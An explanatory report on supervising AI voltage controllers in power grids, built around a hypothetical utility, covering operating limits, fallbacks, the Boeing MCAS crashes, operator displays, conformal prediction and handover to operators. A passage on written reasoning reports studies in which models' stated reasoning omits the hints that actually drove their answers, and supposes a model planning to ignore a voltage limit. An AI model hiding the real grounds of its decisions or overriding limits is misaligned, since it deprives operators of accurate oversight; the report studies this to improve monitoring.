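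A setting within a fixed range can still be illegal. A setpoint of 119 volts gives the last customer 122 at noon but an illegal 113 on a winter evening. Eastmere therefore runs each proposal through a physics-based model of the line, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* recommends, and software rejects those that fail. This check adds little if the model and the AI share an error, such as an outdated record of how the line is connected.

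The limits on change give people time to notice a drift and alarms time to go off. Twelve steps of 0.75 volts in an hour would move the setpoint by 9 volts if nothing else stopped it. Frequent movement also wears the regulator's mechanical contacts. But a rate limit can block a correction that customers need quickly, so Eastmere does not apply one to the fallback.

The fallback setpoint gives the last customer on the line 116 volts on a winter evening and 125 at noon in summer, both within the legal range. The voltage regulator's own controller restores this setpoint automatically, so a broken communications link can't leave a midday setting in place all night.

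Independent protection is a separate, simpler safety function that the AI cannot alter. It needs its own sensor, because if it shared one with the AI and that sensor read two volts low, it would allow a voltage two volts above its limit. The protection's limits are looser than the AI's because it is a backup in case the software that enforces the AI's limits fails.

Eastmere's stopping conditions cover only the situations its engineers thought of. Detecting other unfamiliar situations is harder, and a voltage limit does not solve that problem.

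### What the ISO/IEC documents ask for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published two documents on these limits. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Eastmere's voltage protection is an example of the second kind. The measures TR 5469 describes include detecting problems and switching to another system, supervising the AI with constraints that keep it within safe limits, and using redundant or diverse components.

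ISO/IEC also warns in TR 5469 that the behaviour of models that keep learning in service gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Such models may also give too much weight to common conditions and neglect rare but critical ones. Stiasny and colleagues would freeze the model once it passes its tests. If it later behaves badly, they would record the problem, correct the model and, where necessary, revise the test requirements, because the old tests could still miss similar faults.

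ISO and IEC are also preparing a specification, TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, its first part would set requirements for the same three uses of AI. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

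ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, is about whether someone outside an AI system can intervene in it. The system has to show its state well enough to be controlled, and it has to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. An operator therefore needs a display that shows which setpoint is in force as well as a stop button, and the system must respond to commands even while it is busy.

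The controller in TS 8200 may be a person or another external agent, such as supervisory software, so a utility that wants a person to be able to take over has to specify that. The utility also has to plan the transfer of control, which takes time and can leave both sides uncertain. ISO/IEC counts uncertain states as unsafe, so Eastmere's display should always show whether the AI, the operator or the fallback is setting the voltage.

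ISO/IEC also separates safety from correct operation. A system can be in an unsafe state while working exactly as specified, or fail to do its job while remaining safe. If Eastmere's controller raises the voltage because a faulty meter reads low, the software is working as designed, even if the resulting voltage is unsafe.

### How MCAS gained authority without an adequate new hazard assessment

An automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX also worked as designed on false data, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) contained no AI. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

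In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only in high-speed manoeuvres that also produced a high g-force. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A single faulty sensor could then trigger a movement about four times the original limit. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they did not.

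Boeing had rated unintended activation as a "major" hazard, two categories below "catastrophic", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it, so the test pilots did not face the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts that the same failure would trigger. In a 2020 report, the US House transportation committee noted that federal guidelines allowed four seconds for a response, but that a test pilot in a 2012 Boeing simulator test took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

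On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, and 157 people died. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 report on Flight 610 that Boeing had accepted MCAS's reliance on a single sensor because of wrong assumptions about pilots and an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit.

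The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot's correction. If the pilots corrected less than MCAS had added, the error grew each time. At Eastmere, a limit of 0.75 volts per decision would have the same weakness without the hourly limit and the fixed range.

The pilots also had a fallback, a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the crew used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but the plane was flying fast and the stabiliser was already far out of position, so they could not correct it by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS activated again. A fallback has to work from whatever state a failure leaves the equipment in. Eastmere should therefore test the return to 122 volts from the lowest voltage the AI is allowed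 to set, on a winter evening when the load is heavy.

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares readings from two sensors, activates only once per event and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column.

A comparable change at Eastmere would be to widen the AI's range from 119–124 volts to 117–126. Eastmere would need a new hazard review first, even though the change alters only two numbers in a settings file. The last customer's voltage could fall to 111 or rise to 129, voltages the earlier review did not cover, and the AI's range would reach the limits of the independent protection, leaving no margin. The new review would need tests that reproduce the faults most likely to cause a bad setting, such as a meter that reads low.

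## Transparency of reasoning and what it can show operators

If a faulty meter gives Eastmere's controller a wrong reading, an operator can spot the mistake only if the display shows which reading led to the proposed change. The most immediate reason to demand transparency is therefore to catch a wrong action before it happens. Engineers also want transparency so they can diagnose faults afterwards and, over time, learn where the system is weak. They might find that most of its bad proposals relied on the same cloud forecast.

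An operator approving a setpoint change needs a few facts within about a minute, while an engineer diagnosing a fault can spend a day on thousands of readings. Someone must also look at the display in time to catch a wrong action, and nobody does once the controller acts all night without routine supervision.

### Three things called transparency

Engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants for the US Department of Energy. Designers of remote-controlled robots call automation transparent when the operator doesn't notice it, whereas in control rooms the word usually means that the operator can see how the automation is working. If a vendor offers a utility "transparent" software, the utility should ask which sense the vendor means.

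Even in the control-room sense, "transparency" has three meanings. The first is that the model is interpretable, or simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Eastmere's controller would be interpretable if it raised the setpoint one step whenever the far-end meter read below 116 volts and lowered it one step whenever the meter read above 124. An engineer reading that rule could see at once that if the meter stuck at 115, the controller would keep raising the voltage until it hit a limit.

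Many learned models are too complex to read like this. Engineers can instead run a second program afterwards to estimate which inputs, such as the solar forecast or the far-end meter, most influenced a particular output. This explanation is an approximation and can be wrong even when the model is right. Developers originally devised such methods to inspect their own models, according to Skraaning and colleagues, so a chart that helps a data scientist may not help an operator.

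A large language model can also write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it is hard to check because the same model generates both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning may not be what produced the answer. If Eastmere used a language model to describe the voltage controller's decisions, the description would be even further removed from how those decisions were made, because the language model would have had no part in them.

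Skraaning and colleagues expect the nuclear industry to face a trade-off, because more capable systems have so far been harder to understand. On a narrow task, the trade-off may be small. Before Eastmere buys explanations for a complex model, it should measure how much worse the two-part rule would do than that model on last year's data.

### Chen's model and a display for the voltage controller

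*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out what a display should contain. Its model is based on situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and has three levels of information. Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

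Suppose it is five o'clock on a winter afternoon at Eastmere. The setpoint is 120.5 volts, and the line loses 4.5 volts on the way to the last customer, who gets 116 volts.

| Information | What Eastmere's display shows | A mistake that it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is doing | Proposes raising the setpoint to 121.25 volts. Far-end meter read 116 volts one minute ago | The reading is old, or nearby meters disagree with it |
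| Why | Evening demand should increase the voltage drop to 5.5 volts by 17:30 | A large factory on the line is closed this week |
| What it expects | Last customer gets 115.75 volts at 17:30 with the change and 115 without it | The figures disagree with the engineers' model of the line |
| How sure it is | Nine times in ten, the result should be within 0.5 volts of the forecast | Recent forecasts have missed by much more |

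The operator might know about the factory's holiday when the controller does not. She can then see that the controller's reason is wrong but the mistake is harmless. If the drop stays at 4.5 volts, the last customer will get 116.75 volts, well within the legal range. She can approve the change anyway and tell the engineers that the controller needs the factory's holiday dates.

The display should also show how long the operator has to decide. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) describe a "last time to decide" for grid operators in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, a study by researchers and by companies that run power grids, railways and air traffic. The last time to decide is the deadline minus the time the action takes. If the voltage must be higher by 17:30, and sending the command and adjusting the transformer take two minutes, she has to decide by 17:28,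 which leaves her time to ring the factory first.

More information takes longer to read, and Chen and colleagues do not think every display needs all three levels. In an urgent case, the proposed action and its expected result may be enough. They also argue that more transparency should not always produce more trust, because operators should trust a system less if the display reveals that it is unreliable. A good display increases both the share of right proposals that operators accept and the share of wrong ones that they reject. Chen and colleagues also list an outcome in which the operator rightly rejects a bad proposal but then makes a wrong adjustment herself.

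### What the experiments found

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested Chen's model in a simulation in which participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. One display showed only basic information about the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and a third also added expected results and uncertainty. In each block, the agent's recommendation was wrong for three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

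Participants performed better the more the display showed, and their workload and response times did not increase. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of research based on the model, reports that they were also best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones with the fullest display. A replication also found the best performance with the fullest display, but participants took longer to respond.

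These results are encouraging for cases like the closed factory, because the agent's mistakes also came from facts outside its reasoning. But the participants were college students, and the agent was wrong three times in eight, which gave them a good reason to stay suspicious that operators would not have with a controller that makes one bad proposal a month.

The same review describes an experiment in which people guided a convoy with help from an agent that suggested route changes. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted its suggestions less complacently and chose better routes than when it gave none. When it also gave the age of the information, for example one hour, the benefit disappeared. The researchers suspect that people found the extra detail ambiguous, since an hour-old report of fog might no longer be true. In a second experiment, in which participants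 had information about both routes, the agent's reasons did little to reduce complacency. Eastmere's display also gives the age of a meter reading, so it should show how old a reading may be before staff should disregard it.

Bansal and colleagues add to this doubt by noting that in many earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI did better alone than with a person. In one study, people who tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews were right 51% of the time by themselves and 75% of the time with help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI would have produced the same improvement.

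In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. About 100 online workers in each condition either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI.

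On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which was not significantly different. On beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

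Participants took about 17 seconds to judge a beer review, a wrong answer cost them a few cents, and they learned immediately whether they were right. Grid operators know far more about their task and have far more to lose. But they also work under time pressure, and often nobody tells them afterwards whether a proposal was good.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Mercado and colleagues gave participants no confidence information until the fullest display, whereas Bansal and colleagues gave it to everyone who had the AI's help and then tested what reasons added. Forecasts and honest statements of uncertainty may account for much of the benefit, and reasons for less. However, performance in the vehicle study rose with each level, so reasons may have helped there. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated a similar vehicle display, found that showing uncertainty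 appeared to make the display less usable even as performance improved. Staff may therefore dislike a display that helps them, and a utility that relies on their preferences may choose the wrong one.

### Evidence from control rooms

Few experiments on transparency have tested working operators. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments. Twelve relied on students or other non-experts, and about half concerned military tasks. Transparency tended to help when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, usually without adding to their workload. The results were less clear when people only monitored an agent.

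*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) provides the most relevant evidence, from three studies with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The first two studies concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and protective functions. Crews performed better when displays showed what this automation was doing, with some of the information placed beside the components. In the second study, crews also reported better situation awareness when spoken messages gave the cause of an equipment failure as well as the name of the equipment.

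In the third study, software took over whole procedures and started up the plant from cold while the crew supervised. Separate displays showed the software's past and current actions, but the benefits did not reappear. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews with these displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. The separate screens may have drawn attention away from the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers against assuming that what works for components will work for an agent that runs procedures.

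Eastmere's voltage controller is closer to the components in the first two studies, since it moves one setpoint on one device. Eastmere should show the controller's reasons beside the voltages on the existing network diagram. An agent that restored a whole district after a storm would be more like the software in the third study, and there is little evidence that a display would let a utility's operators supervise it well. Skraaning and colleagues also think it is too early to treat Chen's model as validated, because researchers have put the same information at different levels and have found little or no improvement in situation awareness. The model is still a useful checklist for what a display might leave out.

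### How far to rely on written reasoning

Language models raise a separate problem, because their explanations can sound plausible without being true. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to inspect, so researchers look for inconsistencies, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. For example, they might ask a model whether line A carries more current than line B, and then whether B carries more than A. If the model answers yes both times, with a different plausible argument for each, the arguments can't both be the real reasons for its answers. In the paper's tests, models trained to reason at length before answering were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

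In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested disclosure more directly. Its researchers gave models questions that included hints about the answer and checked whether models that used a hint said so in their reasoning. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that the models did not always disclose the hint. In a control room, the hint could be an old shift note that gives the usual setpoint as 123 volts. A model might propose 123 volts because of the note but offer a sensible justification based on evening demand. The operator would then check the demand forecast, find it correct and never learn about the note.

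Later research has added detail but has not solved the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. A vendor's test on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of how faithful the same model's reasoning will be when it reads alarms. The survey also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can use the reasoning to oversee the model. A model may write only genuine steps and still leave out the factor that mattered most. Monitorability varies sharply between model families, so a utility that changes vendors has to test again.

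The reasoning a model generates as it works can also differ from the explanation in its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap, and some research that *Lie to Me* surveys suggests that the reasoning may be more faithful than the explanation. Where a vendor makes the reasoning available, a utility should keep it with the answer.

Written reasoning is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model's reasoning includes a plan to ignore a voltage limit, staff have good grounds to stop the model. Even when the reasoning looks sound, they need to check the command independently, for example against Eastmere's physical model of the line.

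### Whether reliability can replace explanation

Since explanations can mislead people, a utility might prefer proof that a system works to an explanation of its reasoning. Experience with conventional automation partly supports this view. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects a loss of traction during braking and steering. Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year and see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. They also cite a control-room experiment in which displays that revealed too much about the automation overloaded operators and distracted them from their main work.

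The argument is sound for stability control, which does one narrow job in a very large number of cars. Engineers can reproduce a skid on a test track as often as they like, and a design fault would soon show up in the accident figures. Eastmere has neither advantage. Its controller makes about 105,000 decisions a year at one substation, but if the year included one 12-hour ice storm, only 144 of those decisions were made during it, all in the same storm. The record therefore has the least evidence about the conditions in which the controller is most likely to fail. It also becomes less useful when conditions change, for example when a large battery connects to the line.

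Boeing's MCAS shows what can happen when designers wrongly assume that hidden automation is reliable. Boeing left the system out of the flight crew's manual and the training for pilots moving to the 737 MAX, and gave pilots no way to see when it was active or what it was meant to do. Skraaning and colleagues treat the case as a warning, but they speculate that hiding the system might have been safe if MCAS had compared several sensors and airlines had maintained those sensors better.

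Explanations do not eliminate rare failures either. In unfamiliar conditions, a model can make a confident but wrong forecast and give reasons that support it. But an explanation gives a person or a separate program something to check before the result is known, whereas a reliability record covers only past results.

How far a record of reliability can replace explanation therefore depends on the harm a failure could do. Eastmere's limits and independent protection keep the worst voltage error small, so a controller with a good record could reasonably make routine changes without explaining each one. Operators would still need to see the current setpoint, the expected voltage and the uncertainty, and engineers would need the reasons on request. The case for relying on a good record is much weaker for feeder switching, because an error could kill a worker and a few years without an accident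 would not show that the system properly accounts for repair crews.

### Checks that an operator can run

Eastmere can test whether its explanations help by planting errors in proposals and counting how many its staff reject. It should do this on a simulator, with errors that resemble real faults, such as an outdated meter reading or a forecast for the wrong day. Ten operators each judge 100 proposals with only a recommendation and a confidence range, and another 100 with an explanation added. In each set, 20 of the proposals contain a planted error. The results might look like this:

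| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors rejected, out of 200 | 120 | 100 |
| Correct proposals accepted, out of 800 | 720 | 776 |
| Right decisions, out of 1,000 | 840 | 876 |

With the explanation, staff make the right decision almost 88% of the time, up from 84%, but they miss 100 errors instead of 80. If a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary rejection, Eastmere is worse off with the explanation, so it has to report the rates of missed errors and unnecessary rejections separately. The test probably also overstates how well staff catch errors, because they will be more alert when one proposal in five is wrong than when errors are rare. Eastmere should also time their decisions, since an explanation that takes four minutes to read is useless when staff have only three minutes to decide.

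Engineers can also test whether the stated reason is the real one. If the stated reason for the controller's proposal is the demand forecast, they can replay the decision with a different forecast and everything else unchanged. The proposal should change if the forecast was decisive. They can then alter an input that the explanation did not mention, such as the old shift note, which should leave the proposal unchanged. These tests work for both computed explanations and written reasoning, and they don't require access to the model's internals.

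The confidence range needs its own test. If the controller's forecasts are supposed to be within 0.5 volts nine times in ten, about 900 of every 1,000 should be that close. If only 700 are, the display encourages operators to rely on the controller too much. Eastmere should count separately for winter evenings and other difficult periods, because accurate forecasts on quiet nights can hide bad ones at those times. Bansal and colleagues found that their own model's confidence scores were unreliable until they corrected the scores against past results, and a vendor should be able to show that it has done the same.

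If the explanations make staff miss more planted errors but the confidence range proves accurate, Eastmere should take them off the main screen and keep them available to engineers. The operator would then see the proposed setpoint, the expected voltage for the last customer, the confidence range and the time left to decide.

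## Context awareness and knowing when conditions have changed

On a winter evening, Eastmere's controller proposes a setpoint of 121 volts. For the network in its records, it correctly forecasts that the line will lose 5 volts, which would leave the last customer with a legal 116. But that afternoon, a crew dealing with a fault moved 300 customers from a neighbouring line onto the end of this one, and the records don't show the change. The line now loses 8 volts, so the new last customer gets 113, one volt below the legal minimum.

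Eastmere's operating envelope requires the controller to stop when the line is not in its normal arrangement, but this works only if someone has recorded the change. Much of context awareness is passing on facts that someone in the company already knows. Recognising conditions that nobody has recorded or foreseen is harder.

### The context a system needs

Mussi and colleagues list what grid operators have to know before they act, including measurements, breaker positions, maintenance schedules, planned changes to the grid's layout, forecasts of supply and demand, and how soon a device can operate again. Outside events such as storms, fires, protests or the Olympics also matter. On the railways, controllers may check an AI system's new timetable against information the system doesn't have.

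At Eastmere, this context is scattered:

| Context | Where Eastmere keeps it | Possible result if it is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages and currents | Control system | The controller corrects a problem that has already passed |
| Switch positions | Control system, or the shift log for switches that crews operate by hand | The forecast describes the wrong network |
| Crews at work | Work permit system | A switching command makes a line live while someone is touching it |
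| Planned outages | Maintenance schedule | The controller relies on a line that goes out of service at noon |
| Customers and equipment on each line | Network map | The forecast leaves out a new battery or solar farm |
| Weather | Outside forecasting company | The controller prepares for sunshine and gets a storm |
| Unusual local events | Operators' memories and phone calls | The controller expects normal demand from a closed factory |

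In a chemical plant, the system also needs current data on which product is being made. If a reactor makes several grades of plastic at different temperatures, a controller that still has yesterday's grade on record may change a temperature that is normal for today's.

Every piece of data the controller uses, such as a meter reading, needs a maximum age, after which the controller treats it as missing. A voltage reading may be useless after ten minutes, while a network map can stay correct for months and then become wrong in an afternoon. Checking timestamps won't catch a faulty meter that keeps sending an old value with a new timestamp.

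*GridAnchor* (2026) tested a detector for eight types of false information in AI-run distribution networks. Leaving one type out of training usually made the detector only slightly worse at finding it. The exceptions were slow drifts and replays of old readings, because the errors they cause are no bigger than ordinary ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector's score fell from 0.90 to 0.24 on one of these and from 0.17 to 0.04 on the other. Eastmere should therefore include stuck and drifting meters in its own tests.

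### Disagreement among several models

A learned model can fail abruptly when conditions change. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) compared methods for choosing the output of each power station on a network. When demand on a 118-node test network increased, one neural network's prediction error rose from 0.7% to 78%. Training models to respect physical constraints did not prevent such failures. Only two methods kept violations of the network's limits low, both by doing more computation for each decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) varied both network layout and demand, and concluded that neural networks that estimate power flows are not yet reliable enough for direct use on real grids. The physical model that checks Eastmere's setpoints should therefore solve the physical equations directly instead of using a neural network to approximate the results.

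Eastmere could detect some unfamiliar conditions by checking whether each input is within its training range, but this check would miss new combinations of familiar values. For example, freezing weather and very low demand may each have been common during training but never have occurred together.

Comparing several models can reveal such combinations. Eastmere trains five models to forecast the voltage drop along the line, each on a different random sample of past data. All five learn much the same pattern where data are plentiful, but they may disagree where data are scarce.

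| Situation | Five forecasts of the drop, in volts | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary winter evening | 5.4, 5.5, 5.5, 5.6, 5.7 | 0.3 |
| First evening that a large new battery charges | 4.6, 5.5, 6.3, 7.1, 8.0 | 3.4 |

Eastmere might stop the controller whenever the spread exceeds 1 volt, after checking on past data that larger spreads do go with larger errors.

The models can also agree and all be wrong. On the evening the crew moved the customers, all five would use the old layout and might all forecast a drop of about 5 volts. Adding a different kind of model doesn't help if it relies on the same records.

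### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new forecast, with a stated error rate. Suppose Eastmere wants a range that contains the last customer's true voltage at least nine times in ten.

1. Engineers set aside 19 past forecasts that they did not use to train the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. They calculate how far each forecast missed, in volts, and sort the results: 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1.1.
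3. They take the 18th value, 0.7 volts.
4. The controller adds and subtracts 0.7 volts from each new forecast, so 116 volts becomes a range of 115.3 to 116.7.

They take the 18th value so that the range contains the true voltage at least 90% of the time, provided the new case is of the same kind as the old ones. Under that condition, if the next forecast's miss is ranked with the 19 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. In 18 of those places, it is no larger than 0.7 volts. This holds however the model works, though a less accurate model gets a wider range.

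The range is reliable only if the new case is of the same kind as the old ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities. The condition no longer held after the crew changed the line, because all 19 calibration cases came from the old layout. The controller would have predicted 115.3 to 116.7 volts for a customer who was getting 113.

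*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a limit on how much the guarantee can weaken. The guaranteed rate falls by no more than the distance between the old and new conditions, defined as the largest difference in any one event's probability between the two. At a distance of 0.3, a 90% guarantee becomes 60%. But Eastmere can't calculate this distance for a storm it has never seen.

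A guarantee that holds on average can also hide poor results in difficult conditions, so Eastmere counts results in those conditions separately when it tests its confidence range. Suppose it makes 950 forecasts in ordinary weather, and the range is right for 874 of them. It makes another 50 in storms, and the range is right for 26. Overall, the range is right 900 times in 1,000, exactly as promised, but in storms it is wrong almost half the time.

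Forecasts of power cuts in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) failed in this way. The forecast ranges contained the true value 86% of the time overall, but only 58% for floods and 48% for tropical cyclones. The test year had 1,783 tropical cyclone events, compared with 448 in the calibration data. Correcting the ranges for hazard type helped, but coverage for tropical cyclones still fell short of the target. The effect was smaller in *Data-Driven Generator Transient Prediction for Digital Twin Decision Support* (2026), where ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time overall and 83.1% for the event type with the fewest test cases.

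Eastmere should therefore calibrate separately for storms and other difficult conditions where it has enough cases, and recalibrate when the line changes. In *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026), researchers working on congestion forecasts likewise say that testing a machine-learning model once on a limited set of inputs is not enough.

### Acting, abstaining or handing over

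Eastmere requires a predicted voltage between 115 and 125 for every customer. If the whole conformal range lies within those limits and the five models agree, the controller can act. If the forecast is 115.4 volts, the range extends down to 114.7, so the controller should try a higher setpoint. If no setpoint keeps the whole range within the limits, the controller should not choose one.

In unfamiliar conditions, the controller can abstain, which leaves the present setpoint in force, or hand over to the fallback or an operator. Abstaining is reasonable for a few minutes, but the old setpoint becomes less suitable as demand changes. The fallback of 122 volts is safer on the normal line, where the drop never exceeds 6 volts. With the extra 300 customers, the drop could reach 9 volts on the coldest evening, and the last customer would then get 113 volts, which is below the legal minimum. The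 controller should therefore switch to the fallback and also call an operator.

How readily the system should hand over to an operator depends on the consequences of an unnecessary handover and of an error. If an unnecessary handover costs £1 of an operator's time and a wrong voltage costs £20, handing over is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a wrong voltage exceeds one in 20. For feeder switching, where an error could kill someone, the acceptable chance is far smaller than these methods can establish. Even a conformal range that should be wrong no more than once in 10,000 cases needs at least 9,999 calibration cases, all of the same kind as the case being predicted.

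The controller would make 2,880 voltage decisions a day across Eastmere's ten substations. If it needlessly handed 5% of them to operators, they would receive 144 requests. At a minute each, those would take 2.4 hours, far less than the 48 hours needed to approve every decision, but the requests would not arrive evenly. A storm could make conditions unfamiliar at all ten substations at once and produce 120 requests an hour, or two hours of work for every hour of the storm. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts can lead operators to respond late or misread important information. Eastmere should send one request per line when conditions become unfamiliar, rather than one per decision, and leave the line on its fallback until someone answers.

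Some newer methods abstain when conditions change quickly. In *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025), one such method gave ranges that contained the true value 84% of the time when the inputs changed gradually and 80% when they changed rapidly, compared with 73% and 69% for a competing method. It still fell short of the 90% target, even though its ranges were wider and it sometimes gave none.

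### The competition to warn of failure

RTE, which runs the French high-voltage grid, has tested handovers in its Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. Competitors write software agents that keep a simulated grid running by reconfiguring it and adjusting power stations. Earlier editions scored agents only on how well they ran the grid. Marot (2022), of RTE, judged that these agents were still far from able to run a grid alone and that operators wouldn't trust them.

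In the 2021 edition, agents also had to warn an operator when they were likely to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. Each agent ran part of a standard test network through 24 one-week scenarios, while a simulated opponent disconnected lines at unpredictable times. A warning counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. A warning that named the wrong region, out of three, lost a third of its value.

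An agent that avoided a blackout received 100 points for its warnings, and one that failed without a valid warning lost 200. To discourage constant warnings, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget that represented the operator's time. Each warning used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three.

The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios and failed the other eight. The winner gave valid warnings before five of its failures, and the runner-up before four. Most of the invalid warnings came only ten minutes before the blackout, often just after the loss of a high-voltage line. The runner-up also gave one warning 75 minutes ahead, which was too early to count, and then ran out of budget.

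Marot and colleagues also found that a warning rule has to suit the agent that uses it. Their simple rule warned when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. Across 24 month-long scenarios, it correctly warned of 14 blackouts when paired with an agent that did nothing, but only 10 with an agent that tried to fix problems. The active agent solved many of the overloads itself, so warnings about them wasted the limited warning budget. When the rule also simulated the loss of each vulnerable line, the number of blackouts correctly warned of rose to 21 with the passive agent and 13 with the active one. A utility should therefore retest its handover rules whenever it changes the controller, even if the network stays the same.

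Sixteen failures are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and the simulation represented the operator only as a number. The competition shows how hard it is to give well-timed warnings, but not whether a person could prevent a blackout in 35 minutes.

A larger study, *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024), used more than 40,000 failures of three grid agents. Its models predicted with 87% accuracy whether a failure was imminent, 5 to 25 minutes ahead. If failure were imminent in 1 in 100 situations and the models were equally accurate in dangerous and safe situations, they would still raise about 15 false alarms for every correct one.

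### AI4REALNET and its 2026 challenge

RTE is also a partner in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. The project has a budget of about €4 million and runs until March 2027, according to Bessa (2026) in *AINETUS*. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues separate determining the context from checking the AI's behaviour. This division is sensible because a controller with the wrong network map is poorly equipped to notice the error.

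CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official summary to September 2025, describes 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and software that simulates failures and cyberattacks. It also mentions work on conformal prediction but gives no rates of missed or false warnings. The project has released its grid assistant, AINETUS, as open-source software. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that one of the assistant's intended uses is to alert the operator when poor data prevent full autonomy. Voltage control, the task of Eastmere's controller, is only a planned use, according to LF Energy, the open-source organisation that hosts AINETUS.

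An agent from the project's 2026 edition of the RTE competition completed 189 of 208 final scenarios. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent generates possible actions and simulates the next ten minutes before choosing one, rather than using a learned decision rule.

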